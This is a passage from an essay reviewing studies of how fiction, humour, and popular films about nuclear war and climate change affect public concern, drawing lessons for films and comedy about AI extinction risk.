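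In the experiment with the boy and his dog, students therefore had to confirm that they understood the label before they began. Only 11 of 165 later got it wrong, and the label still had no significant effect. But an experiment with two groups of about 82 people has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if d is at least 0.44. The effect of reading the story was itself about 0.4, so the label could have weakened it considerably without being detected.

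Meta-analyses give some further support to the idea that fiction persuades about as well as fact. Braddock and Dillard describe their results on fictionality as mixed, and The Decision Lab's *Can stories change us?* reports that the pair found no difference between fiction and non-fiction in their effect on intentions. In Oschatz and Marker's data, the immediate advantage over a plain message was 0.07 for fiction and 0.09 for non-fiction. The later advantage was 0.08 for fiction and 0.11 for non-fiction. This later difference was statistically significant but tiny, and only four studies used non-fiction.

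In a 2011 study by Green and Donahue, stories continued to persuade people even after they learned the stories were untrue, according to the notes to an interview with Melanie Green on the podcast Opinion Science.

These results apply best to realistic stories. "Murder at the Mall" describes real events, and nothing in the text suggests otherwise. Viewers can tell without a label that *The Terminator*, with its killer robot from the future, is invented. *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds*, a study of 152 students, found that readers who thought a story more realistic were also more absorbed in it. So the label "fiction" may do little to reduce the effect of a plausible scenario such as *AI 2027*, but an implausible plot could reduce a film's effect whatever its label.

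### Beliefs that outlast the story

Knowing that a story is fiction might only temporarily protect people from being persuaded by it. If they remember a claim but forget that it came from a novel, they may come to believe it more over time. Psychologists call this delayed increase in persuasion a sleeper effect.

Appel and Richter (2007), in *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, tested this on 81 people in Cologne, most of them students. Their main text was a 19-page story about a kidnapping, in which the characters mention 16 supposed facts in passing, eight of them false. A control group read a different story. Half the participants rated their agreement with the claims straight after reading, and the other half two weeks later.

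People who had read false claims endorsed the truth less than the control group did, by 0.34 points on a nine-point scale immediately after reading and by 0.61 points two weeks later. Readers also tended to be less sure of these answers at first, but after two weeks they were about as sure as the control group.

Appel and Richter call this a marked sleeper effect, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests. The gap between true and false claims widened significantly, but partly because agreement with the true claims rose slightly. For the false claims alone, the increase was 0.27 points with a standard error of about 0.18, so it could easily be due to chance. They also did not test whether readers had forgotten where the claims came from, for example by reminding some of them of the story before asking for their opinions.

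The evidence that the effects of stories last is stronger than the evidence that they grow. Appel and Mara (2013) cite further studies in which fiction still had a strong influence after two weeks. Rahmani and colleagues found effects of similar size immediately and after a delay, which in some experiments was months or years. Oschatz and Marker found that the advantage of stories over plain messages stayed about the same for up to six months. These findings count against the older prediction that the effects of fiction soon fade.

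A sleeper effect may also be less likely for famous AI films, because people rarely forget that the Terminator comes from a film. They could more easily forget where they got a background idea, such as the idea that a machine becomes dangerous when it becomes conscious or starts to hate people. Appel and Richter's readers absorbed incidental claims of this kind, many of them false. A film could therefore make people more concerned about AI while giving them a mistaken idea of the danger, which is close to Javorsky's complaint about pictures of the Terminator.

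### Endings

Many disaster stories end with a rescue, and viewers may stop worrying once the danger is over. An unhappy ending could keep them thinking. Green and Brock cite the psychologist Richard Gerrig, who observed that absorbed readers of an unhappy story tend to imagine how it could have turned out differently, which he called anomalous replotting. A film that ends with a rescue already shows how the disaster was averted, but replotting one in which AI wins would mean asking what the engineers or the government should have done, which is close to thinking about prevention.

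There is almost no direct evidence on which kind of ending leaves people more concerned. Green and Brock's two main stories both affected beliefs, although one ends with a murder and the other with an aeroplane rescuing the boy and his dog. So a happy ending does not stop a story from persuading. But the happy story's lesson was about loyalty rather than a danger, and the two texts differ in almost every other way too. Rahmani and colleagues sorted their experiments by topic, setting, delay and purpose, but not by how the story ended.

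In their 2015 theory of emotional flow, Robin Nabi and Melanie Green proposed that changes of emotion during a story, such as a move from fear to hope, keep people absorbed and affect what they do afterwards. If they are right, a film about AI that ends in hope might be more effective than one that is frightening throughout, much as a fear appeal works better with an efficacy statement. The theory has had limited support so far. In the HPV study mentioned earlier, people's perceptions of the vaccine predicted their intentions better than emotional flow did.

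The effect of a hopeful ending probably depends on whether it shows a response that viewers could support. The ending of *WarGames* shows no such response, since the computer itself works out that nobody can win a nuclear war. Reagan still asked his generals about the film.

*AI 2027* would suit an experiment on this question because it has two endings. In one, the companies keep racing and AI wipes out humanity, and in the other they slow down and people stay in control. A researcher could randomly assign half the readers to each ending and compare the two groups' concern, their sense of efficacy and what they do over the following month.

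### Stories about the reader's own life

People may also fail to worry about a danger because of psychological distance, which is how remote an event feels in time, place, likelihood or relation to oneself. Films show the danger happening to someone else. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead made the reader the main character.

Participants first answered questions about their own lives, and an AI system used the answers to write the opening of a story about them. They then continued the story for six or seven minutes while the system suggested phrases they could accept or ignore. In the first experiment's story, the participant had to wait 14 months to see a specialist because of cuts to medical training grants. In the second's, a cyberattack on satellites disrupted the participant's day. The experiments included 1,007 Americans and 894 people, respectively.

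Each experiment had two comparison groups. One read a ready-made text on the same subject. In the science funding experiment this was a story about a girl cured of cancer, and in the satellite experiment it was a scenario from a NATO workshop. The other group used the same writing system to produce an unrelated story, about meeting a celebrity or hearing sounds turn into colours. The table shows the advantage of the personalised stories in standard deviations.

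| Outcome and comparison | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| How close the risk felt, against a ready-made text | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| How close the risk felt, against unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes, against a ready-made text | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy attitudes, against unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

The personalised stories made both risks feel closer by nearly the same amount, but they changed attitudes to satellite policy much more than attitudes to science funding. So making a danger feel close does not reliably change what people want done about it.

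The comparison groups are more relevant to films because a ready-made text, like a film, is the same for everyone. Subtracting the row for unrelated writing from the row for a ready-made text gives a rough estimate of the text's effect. The ready-made texts made the risks feel closer than unrelated writing did, by about 0.44 and 0.52, but the corresponding differences in policy attitudes were only −0.06 and 0.13. If films about AI work the same way, they could make the danger feel much closer while adding little support for regulation.

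Ashkinaze and colleagues think attitudes to science funding were harder to shift because people had already made up their minds. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage over the previous two years, and political ideology explained more of the variation in views on it. Among people who knew little about science funding, the personalised story moved attitudes by 0.32 compared with the ready-made one, while among the rest the effect was close to zero.

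The second experiment also used different policy questions. One measured how important satellite security was to the participant personally, which overlaps with how close the risk feels. But support for spending and willingness to vote against cuts also rose, by 0.51 and 0.41 compared with the ready-made text, so this overlap cannot explain the whole result.

AI catastrophe might resemble either subject. AI gets a lot of news coverage, as science funding does, but many people may never have thought about whether governments should restrict AI to prevent extinction. If Ashkinaze and colleagues are right, stories should affect those people most and have little effect on people who already have a firm view.

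The experiments also suggest that personal relevance matters more than absorption. Personalised stories were no more absorbing than ready-made ones once Ashkinaze and colleagues controlled for how close the risk felt. This sense of closeness explained most of the effect on attitudes that they could account for. But they measured closeness, absorption and attitudes at about the same time, so they could not establish which came first.

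Some participants found the satellite story "a bit too doomsday to be believable", and implausibility made up 37% of the substantive complaints in that experiment. Yet attitudes shifted more than in the science-funding experiment, where such complaints were less common. An AI film may likewise persuade its audience as a whole even if some viewers find it implausible.

Other participants either became so involved in their own difficulties that they stopped thinking about the policy, or complained that the story did not show how policy could have prevented the attack. An AI story could have the same problem if it follows one family's escape and never mentions who could have stopped the system from being built.

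Extinction is also harder to personalise than a missed appointment or a failed card payment. A story about the reader's own life can describe an AI system cutting off her wages or electricity, but it can't describe her life after everyone has died. Stories about smaller AI disasters may therefore feel closest to people. These experiments did not test whether concern about those disasters carries over to extinction.

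## Experiments on humour and satire in serious messages

A film can treat an AI takeover seriously even though everyone knows the plot is invented. A comedy gives its audience another reason to dismiss the danger, because the speaker may not mean it. Researchers who study humour in serious messages therefore expect jokes to attract attention and reduce counterarguing, but also to make audiences more likely to discount the message.

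*Using humor to engage the public on climate change* (Becker and Anderson, 2019) gives two explanations for the drop in counterarguing. Working out a joke takes mental effort that people might otherwise use to think of objections, and people who have just enjoyed a joke have little wish to criticise it. Neither explanation requires people to accept the joke's point, so someone could enjoy a comedy routine about killer robots, raise no objections, and be no more concerned afterwards.

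### Close attention, but not taken seriously

In 2007, Nabi, Moyer-Gusé and Byrne tested whether humour makes people object less to a message but also discount it more. In their first experiment, 212 undergraduates read one of four monologues by the political comedian Bill Maher. Students who found the monologue funnier tended to like Maher more, read more closely and raise fewer objections, but they were also more inclined to discount what he said. These are correlations, so students who already liked Maher may have found him funnier and objected less for that reason.

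In the second experiment, the researchers gave 204 undergraduates one of four versions of a message about profit in medical research, based on a routine by the comedian Chris Rock. The versions differed in how funny they were and whether they named Rock as the source. Students read the funny and serious versions about equally carefully but discounted the funny ones more. Becker and Anderson later adapted the discounting scale, on which people rate their agreement with statements such as "It would be easy to dismiss this video as simply a joke".

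Immediately afterwards, the funny versions were no more persuasive than the serious ones. A week later, Rock's comic text showed a sleeper effect, perhaps because students remembered the point but not that it was a joke. This single result came from about 50 students per version, and later research has not backed it up.

### The average effect of humour

*A Priest, a Rabbi, and a Minister Walk into a Bar* (Walter, Cody and colleagues, 2018) pooled 89 studies of humour and persuasion. It reported correlations, which the table also gives as effect sizes.

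| Outcome | Correlation | Approximate d |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Attitudes | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Intentions | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| All outcomes together | 0.13 | 0.26 |

*On the Effects and Boundaries of Awe and Humor Appeals* (Skurka, Eng and Oliver, 2022) found no effect on behaviour. It also found no general sleeper effect, so comedians who discuss AI should not count on their audience taking the subject more seriously a week later.

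The overall figure of 0.26 for humour is close to the 0.29 that Tannenbaum and colleagues found for fear appeals, but the humour average includes knowledge, which raises it, while the fear average includes only attitudes, intentions and behaviour. On attitudes and intentions alone, humour looks a little weaker than fear.

Persuasion rose with the intensity of the humour up to a point and then fell. Jokes about the topic itself worked better on people who were already highly involved in it, so a sketch about AI risk may be less likely to win over people who have never thought about the subject. Skurka, Eng and Oliver report that parody, which imitates a familiar genre or programme, was the only style of humour in the meta-analysis that changed attitudes (a correlation of 0.22) and intentions (0.14). They add that the reason is unclear, but may be that the parodies were well made and likeable.

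Many experiments also do not isolate humour. Miczo and Zhao, in *The Effects of Humor in the Media*, reviewed 47 articles and found that most studies simply compared something funny with something that wasn't. These items can also differ in their arguments, speaker and production. Nabi and her colleagues found it very hard to write a serious equivalent of political satire. For example, Maher had argued that Americans should have the right to carry only muskets, the guns of the Founding Fathers' time. The joke makes a point about gun laws but would have sounded ridiculous as a serious proposal.

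Satirical news is easier to match with a serious version, because ordinary news covers the same events. *How satirical news impacts affective responses, learning, and persuasion* (Burgers and Brugman, 2022) is a meta-analysis covering 22,969 participants. People enjoyed satire more than regular news with similar content but discounted it more. They learned as much from it as from regular news, and more than people who saw no relevant information. The meta-analysis found limited evidence that satire persuades, and its effects were stronger among students than in the general population. Much humour research uses students, so it probably overstates how persuasive comedy is.

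### Making a problem look smaller

A joke might also make a problem seem less pressing, even to people who accept that it exists. McGraw, Schiro and Fernbach (2015), in *Not a Problem*, tested this by showing people funny and serious versions of public service advertisements about the same social issues. People who saw the funny version judged the issue less important to solve. They then worked with a nonprofit that wanted young adults to know more about sexual health. Its funny advertisements prompted fewer people to look for health information than a serious one did.

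These results are especially relevant to AI because the importance people place on solving a problem is similar to salience, and existential risk already has low salience. The second experiment also recorded what people did, which few studies in this field do. However, both experiments compared funny advertisements with serious ones, so they do not show that a funny advertisement is worse than no advertisement.

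That distinction matters when a funny message reaches more people. If a comic video does half as much good per viewer as a serious one but attracts ten times the audience, it does five times as much good in total. If it leaves each viewer slightly less concerned than before, a larger audience increases the harm. McGraw and colleagues describe a trade-off between reach and the risk of making the problem look unimportant, but a campaigner cannot tell from their comparison which of these two cases applies.

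### Frightening, funny and informative climate videos

Climate change, also a shared danger, is the closest well-studied parallel to AI catastrophe. In *Pathways of influence in emotional appeals*, Skurka, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned a large sample of young adults to watch a frightening, funny or informative video about climate change, or a control video. The funny video was a satirical weather report. Compared with the control, both the frightening and funny videos increased people's intentions to take part in climate activism, but only the frightening one directly increased how risky they thought climate change was.

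On this evidence, comedy could move people to act without making the danger seem greater. However, *Emotional Appeals, Climate Change, and Young Adults* (Skurka, Romero-Canyas and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiment with the same videos and questions and a similar sample, and found none of these effects. The effects of the frightening video also failed to reappear, so the problem was not specific to humour. Public discussion of climate change may have moved on, so that young people no longer learned anything new from videos made a few years earlier. Discussion of AI changes even faster, so the results of an experiment on AI comedy could also become outdated quickly.

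In both experiments, though, the effect of humour on perceived risk depended on age. In the repeat, the funny video increased perceived risk only among people aged 18 to 21. The exact cut-off doesn't deserve much weight, but the age difference fits other research in which young adults respond more to comedy.

Humour can affect older adults too. Skurka, Eng and Oliver tested 1,507 American adults with an average age of 44. They added either uplifting music, to inspire awe, or a comic voice-over that parodied nature documentaries to footage of waterfalls, mountains and forests. In one comic version, a sinkhole warned viewers that it was dangerous. Both kinds of video ended with a call to reduce air pollution or climate change, while a control group watched something unrelated. The table gives approximate effect sizes relative to the control group, calculated from the published regression results.

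| Outcome | Comic voice-over (d) | Awe (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that climate change is happening | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Perceived risk to people | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Support for climate policy | 0.06 (not significant) | 0.23 |
| Intention to engage in activism | 0.11 (not significant) | 0.34 |
| Intention to change personal habits | 0.04 (not significant) | 0.23 |

This is almost the reverse of the 2018 result, in which humour changed intentions but had no direct effect on perceived risk. The videos were very different. The jokes in the nature parody had little to do with climate change, so Skurka, Eng and Oliver suspect that their study may have underestimated humour's potential effect. The risk question measured how dangerous participants thought climate change was, not how worried they felt, so even the positive result provides little evidence about concern.

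Only 23 participants clicked the survey's link to more information about protecting the environment, too few to compare action across the groups.

Viewers did not find the voice-over very funny either, rating it 4.1 out of 7 for amusement on average, against 3.7 for the control videos about travel tips and factories. In another experiment on climate humour, *Engaging the dismissive* (2023), people found the different types of joke about equally amusing. Weak jokes can also increase reactance, the resistance people feel when a message seems to push them. *Two Sides of the Same Quip* (2025) reports that humour reduces reactance to the extent that people find it funny, but also increases it in other ways. A professional comedian might therefore do better than these experiments suggest, and an earnest campaigner attempting jokes might do worse.

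### Late-night satire

Some researchers have used real television comedy instead. Brewer and McKnight (2015) tested climate coverage from *The Daily Show* and *The Colbert Report* on 424 people. Brewer and McKnight (2017) tested a segment in which the comedian John Oliver staged a climate debate with each side represented in proportion to scientific opinion, to mock television debates that give climate sceptics equal time. In both cases, watching the satire strengthened people's belief in global warming.

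Oliver's segment had more effect on people with little interest in climate change. Skeptical Science's *Coming full circle* suggests that these viewers were hearing about the scientific consensus for the first time. Walter and colleagues found that jokes about a topic work best on people already involved in it, which seems to conflict with this result. But the segment contained a simple fact that interested viewers probably already knew, and humour has its largest effect on knowledge. A sketch about AI might work in the same way if it taught viewers something new, such as that the heads of the leading AI companies have signed a statement about extinction.

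The effect can depend on political loyalties. In *Kimmel on Climate*, Skurka, Niederdeppe and Nabi (2019) edited a monologue by the late-night host Jimmy Kimmel into versions with and without humour, and with and without indignation, and showed them to young American adults. The versions without humour helped narrow the gap between Republicans and Democrats in how risky they thought climate change was. By contrast, Brewer and McKnight found no sign that the effect of Oliver's segment depended on party, and the nature parody strengthened belief in climate change among Republicans.

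The target of the jokes may explain some of this disagreement. People tend not to enjoy jokes about someone they like. Climate comedy has often mocked conservatives, whereas the nature parody mocked nobody. But this would not explain the result for Oliver, who mocked sceptics.

Gentle humour can still lead viewers to dismiss a message. Becker and Anderson showed each of 141 students one of three two-minute clips. A playful Weather Channel clip teased both people who worry about climate change and people who don't. In a clip from the satirical outlet The Onion, a fake scientist complained about how much work it takes to keep up the global warming hoax. The third was an unrelated news report. Students were quick to discount the Weather Channel clip, while The Onion's prompted more thought and more counterarguing.

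Counterarguing usually counts as resistance, but here it may have helped. The fake scientist claims that global warming is a lie, so a student who argues with him is defending climate science. The two clips also differed in tone, complexity and source, so the experiment cannot show which difference mattered. Irony is also risky because some viewers take it literally.

### Comedy about AI extinction

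Nobody appears to have published an experiment on comedy about AI causing human extinction, so the best evidence comes from comedy about other subjects, mainly climate change and health.

Climate comedy is a poor guide to AI comedy in one important respect, because the point of a joke about AI risk is easier to mistake. American climate satire has mostly sided with scientists and mocked people who ignore them, as the comet comedy *Don't Look Up* also does. Viewers of climate comedy usually know which side the comedian is on. The *Saturday Night Live* sketch about Dario Amodei instead mocked the person giving the warning. Viewers who enjoyed it could conclude that the danger is invented, or that it is real and the companies are hypocrites for creating it. Such confusion is more likely with AI because experts disagree about the size of the risk and some of the people who warn about it profit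 from the technology.

Extinction may also be too grave for comedy. *Health message outcomes of humor appeals* (2026), a systematic review, advises against humour for severe or high-risk conditions, but also finds that it can relieve distress about illness and can help with audiences who are not motivated to think about a health message. A joke about AI might make the subject bearable enough to keep thinking about, and so prevent the denial that Witte's model predicts, or it might relieve the worry that would have led people to act.

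The audience will probably matter as much as the joke. In *Understanding the many uses of humor*, Gutierrez (2026) describes research in which Nick Carcioppolo, of the University of Miami, concluded that whether humour can change behaviour depends on who is watching. The climate results suggest that young adults and people who know little about the subject are the most likely to respond to AI comedy. The most plausible gain is in knowledge, with a smaller change in attitudes and little or no change in behaviour.

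The Kimmel experiment offers a practical way to test this. Researchers could cut the jokes from one version of a real monologue about AI extinction, then compare how worried viewers of each version are and how highly they rank the risk. A monologue would work better than the Amodei sketch, which has no obvious serious equivalent.

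## Audience studies of films about nuclear war and climate change

The experiments described so far mostly asked people to read short texts or watch clips. People choose to see a film, watch it for two hours, and may hear about it in the news for weeks. Studies of four well-known films, one about nuclear war and three about climate change or a stand-in for it, are therefore a closer guide to how a popular AI film might affect people. Their main weakness is that the viewers were self-selected, and news coverage may also have changed people's views.

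### *The Day After* (1983)

On 20 November 1983 the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a drama that follows people around Kansas City through a nuclear attack and the radiation sickness afterwards. *Remember! it's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012) puts the audience at about 100 million, more than half of American adults. Campaigners for a nuclear freeze, a halt to the build-up of nuclear weapons, held viewing parties to win recruits. Supporters of the government's deterrence policy feared that the film would cause hysteria.

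*The Day After* did not have the effects that either side expected. *Before and the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986) describes national telephone surveys from the evening of the broadcast, some conducted before the film and some after it. The film did not transform people's views of nuclear war or the arms build-up. The study also found no sign of a new movement in messages to the White House, Congress, ABC, counselling services and antinuclear groups. ABC's switchboards took about 1,000 calls, according to Overpeck, or one for every 100,000 viewers, and the hotlines for distressed viewers received few calls.

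Support for President Reagan rose in the surveys, the one surprising result, since many people had expected the film to discredit his policies. The film showed what nuclear war would be like but not how to prevent one. Immediately after the broadcast, Secretary of State George Shultz gave ABC's viewers the government's answer, saying that the country had nuclear weapons only to make sure nobody used them. A film about an AI takeover could also fail to show how to prevent one, and a company or government could then argue that the safest course is to build the technology first.

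Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, reached a different conclusion because they asked about people's feelings, expectations and plans, whereas opinion polls had concentrated on government policy. They surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. After the broadcast, nuclear war was more salient, and people were more likely to say they would take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film. They also felt less able to help prevent a nuclear war, thought they were less likely to survive one, and had less desire to survive it.

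Here, the average sense of efficacy fell while intentions to act rose. This fits poorly with Witte's model, in which frightened people who see no workable response tend to deny the danger. The averages may combine two groups, one that became discouraged and another that became determined. The result also fits the finding of Tannenbaum and colleagues that frightening messages have a small positive effect even without an efficacy statement.

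The main difficulty is that many of the changes appeared in the whole sample, including people who had not seen the film. Schofield and Pavelchak attribute this to the publicity around it. If they are right, comparing viewers with non-viewers understates the film's influence, because the publicity reached both groups. But the Soviet Union walked out of arms talks in Geneva three days after the broadcast, which could have made both groups gloomier about nuclear war. A before-and-after comparison would wrongly attribute any such effect to the film.

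Another study, *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war*, found no effects from watching the film, but people who felt more control over political events were more likely to watch it. A researcher who surveyed people only afterwards might therefore have concluded that the film made viewers feel more powerful. Schofield and Pavelchak compared people's answers with earlier ones and found that their sense of efficacy had gone down.

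### Did it change Reagan's mind?

People who believe films are powerful often cite Reagan, who saw *The Day After* before the public did. He wrote that it left him "greatly depressed", and in 1987 he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that eliminated a class of nuclear missiles.

The first part of this story is well supported because it comes from Reagan himself, but the evidence for a link to the treaty is much weaker. According to Overpeck, Reagan said that after seeing the film he resolved to maintain a deterrent and make sure a nuclear war never happened. Reagan ordered faster work on the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned missile shield, but he had announced it eight months before the broadcast. He also went ahead with new American missiles in Europe. Overpeck concludes that the film had no immediately noticeable effect on Reagan's foreign policy.

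Other events in the four years before the treaty could explain it at least as well as the film. In November 1983 the Soviet military came close to mistaking a NATO exercise for the start of a nuclear attack, and in 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted arms reductions, became Soviet leader. The film may have made Reagan more receptive to an agreement, but his account shows only that it upset him and strengthened a resolve he connected with his existing policies.

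Ordinary viewers also judged the film according to their existing views. A television news programme interviewed two families who had demonstrated on opposite sides of the nuclear debate. They agreed about the film's message, but the family that supported deterrence called the film propaganda, while the family that supported a freeze thought it would wake up complacent people.

### *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004)

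In *The Day After Tomorrow*, global warming shuts down an Atlantic ocean current and brings an ice age to the northern hemisphere almost at once. Some scientists thought such a shutdown was possible, but the filmmakers invented the speed of the freeze. The film is therefore a good test of how a far-fetched plot affects concern about a real danger.

Lowe, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *Does tomorrow ever come?*, surveyed 301 people at a cinema in Norwich, England, just before and just after they saw the film. Only 5% said they had come because they were interested in films about climate or the environment, so this audience was less self-selected than most. Average concern about climate change rose from 4.20 to 4.39 on a five-point scale, or by about 0.23 standard deviations. About 26% became more concerned, 12% became less concerned and the rest gave the same answer. Concern was already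 high before the film, so it may have had little room to rise.

However, people thought it less likely that they would experience climate change in their lifetime. The average rating fell from 5.55 to 5.32 on an eight-point scale, or by about 0.13 standard deviations.

*Double Impact* (Reusswig, Schwarzkopf and Pohlenz, 2004), a larger German study, found a clearer drop in how probable viewers thought a change in the global climate was. It matched questionnaires that 1,118 people in six cities completed before and after seeing the film. The table shows their answers.

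| Answer | Before the film | After the film |
|---|---|---|
| Very probable | 41.8% | 25.7% |
| Rather probable | 49.2% | 62.9% |
| Rather improbable | 7.9% | 10.6% |
| Very improbable | 1.1% | 0.8% |

Most of the shift was from "very probable" to "rather probable", so few people stopped believing in climate change altogether. The German viewers also became more optimistic that people could limit climate change, rather than more fatalistic. The share who called climate measures expensive but necessary and affordable rose from 62% to 71%, and most of the increase came from people who had previously thought the measures would not cost much.

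The two teams explain the drop in probability differently. Lowe and colleagues think the extreme events led to disbelief. In later group discussions, one viewer complained of not knowing "where the truth ended and Hollywood started". But Reusswig and colleagues point out that only about 10% of their viewers thought the film was pure fiction, while about 80% thought it exaggerated something real. They suggest that the film changed what viewers meant by "climate change", from slow warming in distant places to sudden disasters like the film's ice age in New York, and so viewers became less sure that it would happen.

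Reusswig and colleagues admit that this is speculative, but it suggests a problem for surveys about AI. Someone who expects people to lose control gradually, as they hand more decisions to machines, might watch a film about a robot war and find it implausible. If a researcher then asked her how likely an AI catastrophe is, she might think of the robots and give a lower figure, even if the film had made her more worried about AI. The researcher could avoid this by describing the catastrophe in the question.

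The British and German studies both lack a comparison group, as Reusswig and colleagues acknowledge. This matters less than usual for the immediate changes, since little besides the film could have affected the viewers in two hours. But answering the same questions twice can change people's answers, and the viewers knew researchers were interested in their reactions.

Another British team, led by Andrew Balmford, avoided asking anyone the same questions twice by surveying some people before the film and others after it. Inkstain's *Hollywood and Climate Change* (2004) reports that people who had seen the film wanted to spend more of an imaginary $1,000 on limiting greenhouse gases, but understood the science less well. Like the readers in Appel and Richter's experiment, they seem to have picked up false ideas from the story.

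### American viewers and non-viewers

The climate communication researcher Anthony Leiserowitz ran national surveys in the United States a week before the release of the film *The Day After Tomorrow*, three weeks after it and four months later. In a later account of the research, also titled *The Day After Tomorrow*, he reports that 83% of viewers were concerned about global warming, compared with 72% of non-viewers. Viewers were also more likely to think that warming could cause a new ice age. Differences in belief, worry, policy support and intentions remained after he controlled for demographic and political factors.

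These controls cannot remove all self-selection, because two people of the same age, income and party may still differ in how much they care about the climate. A Big Think column argues that films about public issues mostly attract people who already agree with them, citing *The Passion of the Christ*, which drew a strongly religious audience and reinforced its faith. The gap of 11 percentage points corresponds to an effect size of about 0.35, larger than the rise of 0.23 in Norwich, where Lowe and colleagues questioned the same people twice. The countries and questions differed, but self-selection could account for some of the gap.

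Leiserowitz concludes that a film can have a social impact "at scale". About 10% of Americans saw this one. Even if it caused the whole 11-point gap, it would have raised national concern by only about one percentage point, too little for an ordinary opinion poll to detect. Yet that is still about three million people, far more than most campaigns could hope to persuade.

*Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), the article in which Leiserowitz first published the results, distinguishes being concerned about global warming from actively worrying about it, which was less common among both viewers and non-viewers. The article suggests that this difference explains why Americans said they were concerned about global warming but gave it low priority. A film that leads more people to call themselves concerned may therefore do little to make the issue more salient.

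The film did affect one kind of behaviour, visits to websites about global warming. Hart and Leiserowitz tracked six of these sites and found that traffic was higher from ten days before the release until 19 days after it. Publicity must have caused part of the increase, because it began before the film opened. The same may be true of AI films, whose trailers and news coverage reach many people who never see them. Two of the sites missed the first week of extra interest because they launched their pages about the film only when it came out.

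### *An Inconvenient Truth* (2006)

*An Inconvenient Truth* is a documentary built around a lecture on global warming by the former American vice-president Al Gore. It has much less spectacle than *The Day After Tomorrow* and openly argues for action. It is useful here mainly because two researchers studied what its viewers did as well as what they said they would do.

The psychologist Jessica Nolan found that cinema audiences and university students who had seen the film knew more about the causes of global warming, were more concerned and were more willing to reduce their own emissions. When she asked the students about their behaviour a month later, their willingness had not necessarily led to action.

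The economist Grant Jacobsen studied the effect of *An Inconvenient Truth* using records of carbon offset purchases instead of questionnaires. Carbon offsets are payments to projects that reduce emissions, which people make to compensate for their own. In the two months after the film's release, purchases rose by about 50% in areas within ten miles of a cinema that showed it, relative to areas further away. Jacobsen found little evidence that people who bought offsets because of the film bought them again a year later.

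This is some of the best evidence that a film can change behaviour, because it doesn't rely on people reporting their own conduct. Cinemas may have chosen to show the film where people already cared about the climate, but this explanation is less likely because areas that did and didn't show the film had similar patterns of purchases at other times. A 50% rise can still mean few extra buyers if hardly anyone was buying offsets before.

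Nolan's and Jacobsen's results are compatible, because buying an offset takes a few minutes and some money, whereas cutting personal emissions means changing habits. Fear appeals have likewise worked better for one-time actions than for repeated ones.

National polls can't settle how much the film changed public opinion, because concern about global warming was already rising before its release. Gallup (2007) found that the share of Americans who worried a great deal about global warming rose from 36% in March 2006, two months before the film came out, to 41% a year later. But the share had also risen by ten points in the two years before March 2006. It had reached 40% in 2000, during debate over an international climate treaty, and then fallen to 33%.

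### *Don't Look Up* (2021)

*Don't Look Up* comes closest to an entertaining film about human extinction. Two astronomers discover a comet that will destroy life on Earth, and politicians, journalists and a technology billionaire ignore them or try to profit from the comet. Many viewers and critics saw the comet as a symbol of climate change, so the studies measured attitudes to the climate. They do not show whether the film made anyone more worried about comets or about extinction in general.

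For *Narrative Transportation and the Persuasive Power of the Film Don't Look Up*, Merry and Payne surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,045 people in April and May 2022, about four months after the film appeared on Netflix. They asked about concern, motivation to act, policy support, and how absorbed viewers had been in the film. Among both Democrats and Republicans, viewers who were more absorbed held stronger pro-environmental attitudes.

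As with Green and Brock's more absorbed readers, the causation could run in either direction, because people who already worry about the climate have more reason to become absorbed in a film about scientists whom nobody believes. Merry and Payne questioned people only once, after the film, so their data cannot show which direction is correct.

*Did Don't Look Up cause more people to look up?*, by Marshall and Lu, reports on a second survey, which was run nationally by the climate marketing organisation Potential Energy and drew more than 2,700 responses. Support for immediate government action on climate was 1% higher among Democrats who had watched the film, 9% higher among independents who had, and 15% lower among Republicans who had.

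The Democratic figure is too small to mean much, and the other two may be less precise than they look. If 900 of the respondents were Republicans and a quarter of them had seen the film, the margin of error on the difference between viewers and non-viewers would be about 7.5 percentage points. A 15-point gap would then be unlikely to arise by chance, but the true gap could be anywhere from about 7 to 23 points.

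Marshall and Lu describe the differences as effects of the film, but neither their survey nor Merry and Payne's can rule out self-selection. Self-selection usually makes a film look more persuasive than it is, because sympathetic people choose to watch it, but that would not explain why Republican viewers were less supportive than other Republicans. These viewers might have followed politics closely and held firmer views, with some watching the film to see what the other side was saying. Or the film may have actually reduced their support by annoying them, since many people took its foolish president for a caricature of Donald Trump.

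The two surveys do not necessarily conflict. Merry and Payne compared absorbed viewers with less absorbed ones, while Marshall and Lu compared viewers with people who had not seen the film. The film could have put off most Republicans who watched it but won over the minority who became absorbed in it. To test this, researchers would have to survey people before and after a film's release, or pay a random half of them to watch it.

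If there was a backlash, it was probably a reaction to the target of the satire more than to the subject of extinction, and the same may be true of late-night climate comedy. Makers of AI films could reduce the risk by not linking the villain to a recognisable political party.

### Size, duration and action

A full-length film does not seem to affect each viewer much more than a short text or clip does. The rise of 0.23 in Norwich is slightly smaller than the average effects of stories and fear appeals in experiments, which are about 0.3. A film's advantage is the size of its audience, as Rahmani and colleagues concluded about entertaining stories in general.

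The effects of these films also appear to fade. Lowe and colleagues held group discussions with 11 of the Norwich viewers a month after the film and found that the sense of urgency had weakened. One viewer said "the feelings fade". Reusswig and colleagues reached 149 of the German viewers by telephone after about four weeks and could match 101 of them to their earlier answers. The doubts that the film had raised were fading too, since these 101 viewers' estimates of the probability of climate change had moved part of the way back to where they started.

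Experiments on stories have found longer-lasting effects, in some cases for months. This is possibly because many of those stories dealt with subjects people seldom hear about, so nothing later displaced what they had read, whereas climate change and AI are constantly in the news. However, the evidence that the films' effects fade is weak, because it comes from small groups of people who volunteered for a second interview.

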